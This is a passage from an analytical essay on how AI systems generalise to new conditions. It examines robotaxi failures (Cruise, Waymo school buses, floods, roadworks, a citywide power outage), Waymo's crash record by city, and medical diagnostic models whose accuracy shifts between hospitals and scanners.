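Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit the pedestrian, Cruise's program had predicted paths that could bring the two together, but it did not account for a possible collision. It then lost track of her for much of the time before she entered the Cruise car's lane. According to Exponent's analysis, braking at the moment she entered would have avoided any contact. The program sent the command to brake about half a second later, and the Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph.

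Few people could have reacted in under a second, so it isn't clear that a human driver would have avoided this impact. Exponent thought that at least some drivers would have braked or swerved. Koopman criticizes the car for speeding up earlier, while the pedestrian was crossing its lane. It had more than doubled its speed because the program predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for someone in a crosswalk.

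The comparison with human drivers is much clearer after the impact. The car stopped with the woman underneath, but the program recorded a side impact instead of a frontal one. It was set to pull over after a side impact, so the car started moving again about a twentieth of a second after stopping. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the program also got the car's location wrong and did not register that it was already in the lane next to the kerb.

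The program stopped the car when a wheel began to slip. If it had not, the car might have gone on for up to 100 feet. One of the car's cameras showed the woman's legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not label or track them.

Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. Few drivers have ever been in this situation, but they don't need that experience to realize that a person who disappears in front of a car may be underneath it. Even infants seem to expect hidden objects to go on existing, but Cruise's program did not use that expectation. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) describes the program as having in essence forgotten the pedestrian.

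This is the best example here of the failure described in the third premise, where a machine lacks something so basic that no examiner would think to test for it. The car's perception failed first, but its planning was also poor. Staff at Cruise's remote assistance centre connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, while it was still dragging her. If the car had been required to wait for them before moving, it would not have dragged her, even though it had misread the impact.

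### Driving on past school buses

In most of the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. This situation is common on school days.

In autumn 2025, cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, repeatedly broke this rule. In its recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, Waymo says that its cars would stop or begin to stop for a bus, and then drive on before the bus had pulled in its arm (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025).

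Waymo had programmed its cars to avoid delaying buses. In August 2025 it released software with a new method for predicting other road users' intentions. With this software, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to get out of the way. The car had almost certainly recognized the vehicle as a bus or another priority vehicle. Its prediction was wrong, and its planning software then prioritized clearing the road over waiting.

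A person could make this mistake, but it would be odd if they knew why the bus had stopped. The mistake was also hard to predict from Waymo's earlier driving, because the rule about not holding up buses had been in the software before August without causing this behaviour. Koopman argues in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that if the failures were new, the safe miles before them came from different software and did not predict safety around school buses.

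Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November 2025 and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 police citations linked to the fault and no collisions. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles in November 2026, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update.

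The update may still have reduced the rate of incidents. The software had been in wide use for only about two months before the repair, and NHTSA had much longer to collect incidents afterwards. For example, if there had been 12 incidents in the first 2 months and 18 in the next 6, most would have happened after the repair even though the monthly rate had halved. In its query, NHTSA will examine whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

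One of the later incidents had a different cause. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo that was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up children in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. After three human drivers passed the bus, the Waymo sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A fourth driver passed before an agent in Michigan answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus, followed by a fifth human driver.

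When its perception was uncertain, the program did as a careful driver would and stopped to send the agent a question. The agent, whose job was to answer it, made the decisive error by answering wrongly. That error, and the five human drivers who did not stop, make it less clear that a competent person would have managed.

Waymo's chief safety officer says in Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* that the company's cars do better than human drivers around school buses. Koopman roughly estimates that they are perhaps ten times worse. Neither gives the number of stopped buses that each kind of driver meets, which a proper comparison would need.

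### Water, cones and police signals

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed and drove on. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because their software could let them do the same on other fast roads.

The car detected the hazard, but its planning failed. The program slowed the car instead of stopping it, perhaps because stopping on a fast road is also dangerous, though Waymo's account does not give a cause.

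Sivak and Schoettle wanted machines to be tested on recognizing a flooded road. This car would probably have passed, so an examiner would also have had to check what it did next. Waymo's first remedy was to stop its cars from driving at times and places with a raised risk of flooding on fast roads. This reduced their operational design domain but did not teach them to handle floods.

A competent driver would have stopped, but many people do drive into floodwater. The US National Weather Service has a long-running campaign, "Turn Around Don't Drown", to dissuade them. Licensed drivers may therefore be less reliable in floods than the invented figure of 95 per cent in the earlier example suggests.

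Roadworks are much more common than floods, and highway authorities usually plan and mark them in advance. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes six cars that drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix in April, five of them on the same day. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

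Waymo gives two causes. Some cars failed to recognize the construction zone, a failure of perception, and others gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, a failure of planning. The cars in Phoenix missed the signs, while the Bay Area incidents involved one or both causes. Nearly all human drivers can handle a line of cones, so this is close to a textbook case of brittleness.

Twelve of these thirteen incidents happened on just two days, a real example of how copies of one program share their mistakes.

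Waymo updated its software in June after recalling 3,871 vehicles. The update improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and made cars slow down when they might be in one. In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) reported on 30 November that the company had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles after cars entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Police officers directing traffic are less common than traffic lights, but every licensed driver has to obey their signals.

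### Traffic lights without power

On 20 December 2025, a power failure put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Drivers there should treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo's cars follow the same rule. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

The cars sometimes sent a remote agent a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited for the answer. This had worked in smaller power failures, but on 20 December too many requests came in at once, and some cars stood still at junctions while they waited.

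A small excess of requests can cause long delays. Suppose the agents can answer 10 requests a minute. If 9 arrive each minute, few cars wait long. If 12 arrive, the queue grows by 2 a minute, so after an hour 120 cars are waiting and a new request takes 12 minutes to reach an agent. Each car behaves the same way in both cases, so testing one car at one dark signal would not reveal the problem.

Waymo (2026) reported to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some of them caused by ordinary traffic. After over 96 per cent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo suspended its service just before 6 p.m. and has since given its cars information about which areas have lost power, so that they request help less often.

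Even a fairly small share of stranded cars can do harm. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identifies 42 reported incidents with automated vehicles that day, compared with 6 on the Saturday before. A stopped Waymo held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire. One emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call to Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold. The agency cautions that its records were not made to measure such effects, which are hard to separate from those of the power failure itself.

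Perception and planning mostly worked. The cars failed because of a policy about when to ask for help, which made each car more careful but the fleet less reliable. Human drivers also got stuck, and police had to direct traffic at some junctions. But a delay in getting help could not stop all the human drivers at once, because each could decide alone when to go. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Smith calls the conditions unusual but foreseeable. He adds that if the power failure had also cut off wireless communication, the cars could not have received any help.

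### How unusual the situations were

The table compares the cases. "Judgement" covers prediction and planning, including the choice to ask for help.

| Case | How unusual for a driver | Perception | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Ordinary | Failed | Failed |
| Cruise, after the impact | Very rare | Failed | Failed |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Ordinary | Mostly worked | Failed |
| School bus, 12 January 2026 | Ordinary | Uncertain | Car asked, and a person answered wrongly |
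| San Antonio flood | Occasional | Worked | Failed |
| Closed freeway lanes | Ordinary | Failed in some cars | Failed in some cars |
| San Francisco power failure | Rare on that scale | Mostly worked | Overloaded remote assistance |

Only the Cruise collision and the power failure were rare, though drivers know what to do at a single dark signal. A stopped school bus or a row of cones is too common to be called an edge case, a term companies sometimes use for such events, as Cruise's chief executive did after the collision. The term can also make a failure seem more excusable than it is. A company can easily test its cars with a stationary school bus on a track, even though it can't test them in every possible situation.

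These cases support part of the fourth premise, which holds that machine failures are unfamiliar. Anyone could have listed school buses, floods and roadworks as situations to check, but hardly anyone would have predicted that a car would pass a school bus to get out of its way, or recognize deep water and keep going.

The people in these cases failed in more familiar ways. A bored operator looked at her phone, a driver hit a pedestrian without braking, and several drivers ignored a school bus. But knowing about such errors didn't prevent them. Uber relied on its operator as the main protection in an emergency, although people typically get distracted when they watch a machine that rarely needs help.

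The cases also show that better sensors would not be enough. A sharper camera might have helped Cruise's program recognize the woman's legs, but it would not have stopped the Waymo in San Antonio, which had already detected the water. Testing only how well a car recognizes objects would not reveal failures in which the car detects a hazard but does not stop.

### Why strange cases cannot show how common they are

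These incidents don't show how often automated cars fail strangely, because people picked them out for being strange or alarming. Suppose two fleets each make 1,000 driving errors in a year, and 10 of the errors are strange in the first fleet and 300 in the second. If investigators and journalists write about only the eight strangest errors from each fleet, readers can't tell from those reports which fleet makes more strange errors.

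Whether failures are discovered also depends on how the cars are observed. Koopman notes that most of the reports about school buses came from Austin because buses there carry cameras that record passing vehicles. In Atlanta, somebody had to see a car break the rule and report it. The Austin school district had documented 19 incidents by late November, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo, but a city without cameras could have had as many incidents without recording any.

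Other kinds of selection make machines look worse than people. A fault in one program can lead to a national recall and a public explanation, while a human driver who makes a similar mistake may get a fine or no penalty. The five drivers who passed the bus on 12 January are in an NTSB report only because a Waymo passed it too, so the incident does not show that people pass school buses five times as often as Waymo's cars do.

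## What the driving record shows about new cities and conditions

A count of every crash over a known distance can show how often a fleet fails, which reports of strange failures can't. Waymo publishes the largest such count for driverless cars. Because Waymo has entered one city after another, its record can also show whether a machine's performance carries over to new places.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car. It reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas (about 3, compared with an expected 58), and 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury (about 180, compared with an expected 1,020). Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it hasn't yet driven far enough for a reliable comparison.

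### Building a human benchmark

Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports that NHTSA requires from every operator. It calculates the crash rate for human drivers by dividing the number of vehicles in police-reported crashes by the miles driven, using state data for the areas where it operates. It leaves out freeways, where it has driven relatively few miles.

It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because roughly 32 per cent of them go unreported to the police. With only 68 of every 100 recorded, the true number is about 1.47 times the recorded one (100/68). Without this correction the reduction would be about 74 per cent instead of 82, so most of the gap between the human and machine rates has another source.

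The last adjustment is for location. Suppose people have 6 crashes per million miles in a city's centre and 2 in its suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving in the centre. Their average is 3. If Waymo does three quarters of its driving in the centre, its crash rate should be compared with a human rate of 5. This calculation weights the human crash rate in each area by Waymo's share of driving there, just as a test score weights the error rate on each kind of case by how often that kind appears. Waymo can't make the same adjustment for time of day, because the public data give human mileage only as an annual average.

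*Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Empty cars have nobody inside to get hurt, so the injury figures look somewhat better than the driving was. Crashes that set off an airbag are a useful check, because Waymo's airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard. Waymo had 82 per cent fewer of those crashes too.

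### One fleet in five cities

| City | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

The reductions vary mainly because the human benchmark varies. Waymo's highest crash rate is less than twice its lowest, while the highest human rate is more than three times the lowest. Waymo (2026) quotes Carol Flannagan, a University of Michigan researcher, as saying that the consistency across locations supports the conclusions. Waymo's own crash rates show that consistency better than the percentage reductions do.

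An independent study gives different human crash rates. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined crashes from 2021 to 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body. They read the operators' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22 per cent of them to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68 per cent fewer per mile than human drivers had. They also had 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries.

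In this study, the human injury rate in San Francisco is only 1.27 per million miles, slightly below the rate in Phoenix. The IIHS study doesn't correct for unreported crashes, and its San Francisco area includes Oakland and other places where Waymo rarely drove. It puts Waymo's injury reduction at 81 per cent in Phoenix, 77 in Los Angeles and 76 in San Francisco. San Francisco therefore has the smallest reduction of the three with the IIHS benchmark and the largest with the other, although the IIHS figures for Waymo are based on only 14 injury crashes. There is good evidence that Waymo has fewer injury crashes in each of these cities, but the differences between the cities don't support strong conclusions.

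The IIHS team found a reduction of only 35 per cent in crashes of all kinds in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent reporting may explain the figure. The team's numbers fit that explanation, because more than half of the human crashes in San Francisco's police records involved an injury, compared with 29 per cent in Phoenix. Many minor human crashes in San Francisco may be missing from the records.

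Performance has also held up as the fleet grew. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, warns in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so old miles may not describe the current cars. But Waymo had already reported an 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes at about 170 million miles. For the total to stay at 82 per cent, the next 100 million miles must have been about as good as the earlier ones.

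### Before the first driverless mile

A new city is less new to Waymo's cars than to a driver who has just arrived. Google's cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, drove in places that Google had mapped in detail, and Waymo also starts in a new city with people at the wheel. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) cites a report that the company's work in Tokyo would begin with driver-operated test rides to collect data. Waymo's first cars in Munich will not drive themselves either, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Have 16 Times Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026).

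Driverless service then grows gradually. In San Francisco, Waymo's cars drove 70,000 miles without a driver in 2022, 2.5 million in 2023 and 13.5 million in 2024. Expansions have since become larger. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes an expansion in five areas within one week.

The driving record in the five cities therefore reflects both the cars and Waymo's preparations. It is good evidence that the company can prepare a fleet for another warm American city, but weaker evidence of how the cars would handle a place nobody had prepared them for. Waymo also chose the cities and could delay any launch that looked risky, so its successes there are not a random sample of how the cars would do elsewhere.

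The first months in a city should be the most informative, but they contain few miles. By the IIHS study's figures, Waymo's cars drove about 765,000 miles in their first calendar year of driverless operation in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin combined. They had 2 police-reportable crashes, both in Austin. Human drivers would have had about 2.7 over the same miles. With so few crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from a tenth of the human rate to nearly three times it.

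Atlanta, the newest city in Waymo's table, provides better evidence. In the first 5.4 million miles there, injury crashes were 86 per cent below the benchmark. The absence of serious-injury crashes in Atlanta through June is weaker evidence. At the human rate, about 1.9 would be expected, so a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had none about 15 per cent of the time.

Insurers face the same problem when they price coverage for a city with no driverless record. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) used 648 reported Waymo crashes in four cities to predict crash rates in others. Its prediction for Boston ranged from 0.14 to 8.3 crashes per million miles. The mileage for each city was a rough estimate, so the exact limits deserve little weight, but a wide range is to be expected. Another 50 million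 miles in Phoenix would add little information about how much cities differ. Jang calculates that data from about twelve cities would be needed to tell reliably whether a more refined measure of their similarity improves the predictions.

### Crashes at junctions and from behind

Waymo's advantage over human drivers depends heavily on the type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections, 96 per cent fewer than the 404 expected from the human benchmark. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, only 48 per cent fewer than the expected 169, and these 88 made up almost half of all Waymo's injury crashes.

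The likely explanation is that other drivers run into the back of Waymo's cars. The IIHS team found that Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40 per cent less often than human-driven cars were. The 40 per cent figure is based on 13 crashes and could be due to chance.

The pattern extends beyond Waymo. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to classify crash reports from all American operators. Among the more serious rear-end crashes, the automated car hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit it. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. The ratio was similar without the largest operator, though it was based on very few crashes.

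A car waiting at a light can do little to avoid being hit from behind. Waymo's cars could make such crashes more likely by braking for no good reason, but then human drivers would probably hit Waymo's cars more often than they hit each other, and the IIHS data show no sign of that.

The intersection result is more relevant to new conditions because drivers at intersections have to predict what several other people are about to do. Wrong predictions contributed to several of the strange failures on record. In ordinary intersection traffic, Waymo's cars evidently make few wrong predictions that lead to injuries.

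### Snow, storms and freeways

Waymo's record includes almost no driving in snow, because its five cities get very little. It includes some driving in rain, and 2 of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study happened on wet roads, but we can't calculate a wet-road crash rate without knowing how many miles the cars drove on wet roads.

The worst weather is also missing from the record, because Waymo can stop service when it comes. In May 2026 the company suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather (SFist, 2026). People who drive through a storm add their crashes to the human benchmark, while a parked Waymo adds no miles or crashes to Waymo's record. Staying off the road is a sensible precaution, but it means the low crash rate doesn't show how the cars would drive in such a storm.

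Freeways are a harder test of transfer, because Waymo's cars had problems there despite years of preparation. Waymo began freeway rides in California in November 2025. A year later the state barred its driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard", after more of them entered closed lanes and one tried to get around Highway Patrol cars. Waymo then paused freeway rides in every city, for the second time in 2026. Waymo says the latest incidents caused no collisions or injuries. If so, they would not count in a crash rate, and Waymo has not published one for freeways.

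### Other companies' cars

No other company has a record comparable to Waymo's. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that operators must report crashes but not miles, and that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Cruise had 41 police-reportable crashes in driverless operation, 38 of them in 2023, but nobody can tell whether that is a lot without knowing how many miles its cars drove. The California State Assembly notes that Cruise has since lost both its driverless permits.

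Tesla's crash rate can be roughly compared with Waymo's. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) counts 14 reported crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles in Austin, or 17.5 per million. The title's comparison with human drivers is unreliable because operators report bumps that most people would never report. Waymo files under the same federal rules, and the 648 crashes in Jang's insurance study come to fewer than 6 per million miles. Tesla's rate would be higher even at the low end of its margin of error, about 10 per million. The two fleets drove in different places, and the estimate of Tesla's mileage may be off, but the gap is too large to assume that Waymo's record describes Tesla's cars.

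*Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reports Tesla's July 2026 announcement that its robotaxis had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles with no "notable" incident. At the human crash rate Waymo uses as its benchmark for Austin, people would also drive that far without an injury crash about 29 per cent of the time. Tesla's newer Cybercab had eight crashes in its first two months of service (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* adds that four happened in driverless service at about 8 km/h or less, and that both injury crashes happened during tests with a human driver.

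### A low average and recurring odd failures

Waymo's cars can have far fewer injury crashes than people and still drive past stopped school buses or into floodwater. Suppose, with invented figures, that in ordinary traffic people have 4 injury crashes per million miles and a fleet has 0.6. Odd situations come up 100 times per million miles. People mishandle 1 per cent of them and the fleet mishandles 20 per cent, and one in 200 mishandled situations injures someone. The fleet then mishandles 20 odd situations per million miles while people mishandle 1, but those 20 add only 0.1 injury crashes to the fleet's total. That brings the total to 0.7, which is still about 82 per cent lower than the total for people.

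If the fleet moves to a city where odd situations are ten times as common, its rate rises to 1.6 while the human rate barely changes, so the reduction falls to about 60 per cent. The fleet is still much safer than people, but its old average would have been a poor estimate of its new one.

The steady average across five cities counts against a strong version of the third premise, that a machine's good results give no reason to expect good results elsewhere. The odd failures support the weaker claim that a good average can hide situations the machine handles badly. A passenger choosing a taxi in Phoenix mostly needs to know the average, but an official deciding whether to allow the same cars in Minneapolis in January also needs to know how they drive in snow, and 271 million miles in warm cities provide almost no direct evidence of that.

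## Diagnostic systems in new hospitals

When a hospital buys a diagnostic model, the developers have tested it on other hospitals' scanners and patients. Before using the model on current patients, the hospital can check it on its own old scans, whose outcomes are already known. This check is called external validation if the hospital supplied none of the model's training data.

Diagnostic models have failed external validation in two ways. Some still rank sick patients above healthy ones, but all their scores have shifted, and a new threshold corrects most of the errors. Others relied on cues that exist only at the original hospitals, which no change of threshold can fix.

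### Scores and thresholds

Most diagnostic models give each patient a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the model reports a finding. That choice is the model's operating point. Two rates describe how the model performs there:

sensitivity = sick patients flagged / all sick patients

specificity = healthy patients not flagged / all healthy patients

Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity. A third measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

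Suppose healthy patients' scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 and sick patients' scores follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1 gives a sensitivity and specificity of 84 per cent each, and the AUROC is 0.92. The hospital then buys a new scanner that lowers every score by 1. Sensitivity falls to 50 per cent and specificity rises to 98 per cent, but the AUROC is still 0.92 because the order of the scores hasn't changed.

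| Situation | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old scanner | 1 | 84% | 84% | 0.92 |
| Every score falls by 1 | 1 | 50% | 98% | 0.92 |
| Every score falls by 1 | 0 | 84% | 84% | 0.92 |
| Only sick patients' scores fall by 1 | 1 | 50% | 84% | 0.76 |
| Only sick patients' scores fall by 1 | 0.5 | 69% | 69% | 0.76 |

In the last two rows, the new scanner doesn't show part of the disease, so sick and healthy patients look more alike. Changing the threshold in those cases reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

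A hospital could easily overlook the problem in the second row. If 100 of its 1,000 patients are sick, the model misses about 16 cases and raises about 143 false alarms with the old scanner, but misses 50 and raises about 21 with the new one. Total errors fall by more than half, so a manager who tracked only overall accuracy would think the model had improved.

### A chest X-ray model in Stanford and Hanoi

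Real models show the same pattern. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and set a threshold for each finding using NIH data. They then tested both networks, with the same thresholds, on X-rays from Stanford Hospital in California and two hospitals in Hanoi.

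At Stanford, the convolutional network ranked patients almost as well as before, with its average AUROC over eight findings falling from 0.857 to 0.824. Its AUROC for edema, which is fluid in the lungs, was still 0.83, but its sensitivity for edema fell from 0.424 to 0.008. It flagged only one of the 121 X-rays that showed edema, and the other network, a vision transformer, flagged none.

The convolutional network's sensitivity for an enlarged heart fell from 0.409 to 0.136, while the transformer's sensitivity for a partly collapsed lung rose from 0.495 to 0.700. Because the thresholds failed in different directions, a single correction to all the scores would not have been enough. Chapagai and colleagues recommend resetting the thresholds on a local sample before use.

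In Hanoi the convolutional network's average AUROC over ten findings rose from 0.829 to 0.893, probably because the labels there were more accurate. Five radiologists had agreed on each Hanoi label, while software had extracted the NIH labels from written reports. Such software makes mistakes. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) show a Boston hospital report that the software labelled as pneumonia, although the report found nothing "to suggest pneumonia". Some of a model's apparent errors at its original hospital may therefore be errors in the labels, and a change in AUROC between hospitals can reflect the labels as well as the model.

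Chapagai and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most affected a model's answer, would help doctors spot its mistakes at a new hospital. The heatmaps hardly helped. In Hanoi, 57 per cent of the convolutional network's flags were false alarms. Keeping only the half in which the network was most confident reduced that to 42 per cent, while keeping the half whose heatmaps concentrated most on the chest reduced it only to 50 per cent.

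Among flags made with the same confidence, those with heatmaps concentrated on the chest were slightly more often wrong at NIH but more often right in Hanoi. As a result, when the researchers calibrated a check on the model at NIH and used it in Hanoi, including the heatmaps made the check worse. This shows that a safeguard can also fail to carry over to new conditions.

### Three mammography machines

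A new scanner can have the same effect as a new hospital. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial model on 22,673 mammograms (breast X-rays) from a Swiss screening programme that used three makes of machine. Two radiologists had already read each mammogram, and any that either found suspicious had gone to a conference for discussion. The study is unusually helpful because it gives results for both the model and people on the same machines.

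| Machine | Model, one threshold for all | Model, a threshold for each machine | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 90.5% / 76.9% | 87.8% / 87.6% | 83.8% / 97.6% |
| GE | 90.5% / 77.6% | 90.5% / 83.1% | 95.2% / 97.6% |
| Philips | 65.7% / 95.4% | 77.1% / 92.0% | 94.3% / 96.9% |

Each cell gives sensitivity, then specificity. With one threshold, the model's results on the Philips machine resemble the second row of the earlier table, with low sensitivity and high specificity. The scores had shifted as that row describes. Cancers that the radiologists found had a median score of 28 out of 100 on the Philips machine and about 75 on the other two. An executive at the company that makes the model said that most of its training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines.

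The change of equipment badly affected the model, but the radiologists apparently had no such trouble with the Philips images. This is some of the most direct evidence for the argument's second and third premises.

The comparison favours the radiologists in two ways, but neither explains why the model missed 12 of the 33 cancers they had found on the Philips machine and only 4 of the 82 they had found on the other machines. First, the comparison counts only cancers that the radiologists found or that were diagnosed within a year, so it leaves out any that the model detected but doctors missed for longer. Second, it compares one model working alone with two radiologists and a conference.

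Blum and colleagues suggest that the model may need to be withdrawn from some machines, because it still did poorly on the Philips machine with a threshold set for that machine. That may be too pessimistic about how well the model transfers. With separate thresholds, the average of sensitivity and specificity was 84.6 per cent on the Philips machine, 86.8 on the GE and 87.7 on the Siemens. With only 35 cancers on the Philips machine, a gap that small could be due to chance. The model fell well short of the radiologists' average on the Philips and GE machines, and was 3 points behind on the Siemens. The Philips machine differed from the other two mainly in its shifted scores.

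Thresholds also go out of date when a hospital replaces or updates its equipment. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) first tested Google's mammography model on past scans of 115,973 women from five British screening services. Including cancers diagnosed over the next three years, the model found 54.1 per cent of cancers, while the first radiologist to read each scan had found 43.7 per cent. The model also raised slightly more false alarms.

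The researchers then ran the model silently at 12 London sites, so it didn't affect anyone's care. Its AUROC was 0.98, the same as on past scans judged by the same short follow-up. But it was now 2023, and they had set the thresholds using scans from around 2016. At the two services involved, the model would have called back 11.3 and 12.3 per cent of women for more tests, compared with 3.8 and 5.3 per cent for the first radiologist. After about two weeks they raised the thresholds, and the model's rates fell to 6.7 and 10 per cent.

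New equipment probably explains part of the shift. In the past scans, the model called back 10.9 per cent of women scanned on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3 per cent of those scanned on an older one. The radiologists were also giving fewer false alarms than in 2016.

Even a software update can disrupt a diagnostic model. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which a model began to call back several times as many women after an update to the machines' image processing. This closely fits the definition of brittleness, since people could hardly see the difference in the images, although resetting the threshold brought the callback rate back to normal.

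Such changes are common. The audit covered 498 British machines of seven models, and each model had between two and seven software versions in use. Siemens machines used from 80 to 150 per cent of the standard X-ray dose. Machines of the same model at two hospitals may therefore produce noticeably different images.

### Models that learned the hospital

The best-known early failures were worse because the models ranked patients less accurately at new hospitals. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia using X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Its AUROC was 0.931 on new X-rays from those two hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University.

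About 34 per cent of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 per cent of those from NIH, so an image's source was a strong clue to the diagnosis. On a test with 1,000 X-rays from each hospital, a rule that gave every Mount Sinai image the same high score and every NIH image the same low score would have an AUROC of 0.79, counting ties as half, without using any information about the lungs. Networks could tell the two hospitals' images apart almost perfectly, partly from the metal markers that technicians place at the edge of the image to show left and right. This shortcut was useless in Indiana, where pneumonia was also rare.

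Chest X-rays still contain cues to which collection they came from. Rafferty and Rajan trained a model that could tell four widely used public collections apart with near-perfect accuracy. They also describe medical devices that a model can use as shortcuts, such as breathing tubes, which suggest that a patient is very ill, and pacemakers, which suggest heart disease. A model that depends on such a device will miss patients who have not been treated yet.

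In 2021, DeGrave and colleagues studied COVID-19 models that also relied on recognizing which collection an image came from. The models had an AUROC above 0.99 on images from the original sources and about 0.7 on images from elsewhere. That year, Michael Roberts and colleagues reviewed dozens of models for detecting COVID-19 or predicting its course from chest images, and judged none fit for clinical use. In these cases, test scores were high because of a flaw in how researchers had assembled the data, and testing at one outside hospital was enough to reveal it.

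A third failure involved a product already in wide use. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, offered hospitals a model that predicted sepsis from patients' records. This was the system that staff had to switch off during the pandemic. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but the model's AUROC in Michigan was 0.63. At the threshold they tested, it raised an alarm for 18 per cent of all patients and still missed two thirds of those who developed sepsis.

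Epic replied that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. Tuning the threshold would have changed the balance between missed cases and false alarms, but could not have raised an AUROC of 0.63. In 2022 the news site STAT reported that Epic had revised the model, changed its definition of when sepsis begins and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data first. These changes amount to accepting that the original test results were not enough to predict how well the model would work in a new hospital.

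These cases support the third premise but, like the strange failures of automated cars, they don't show how common such failures are.

### How much performance usually falls

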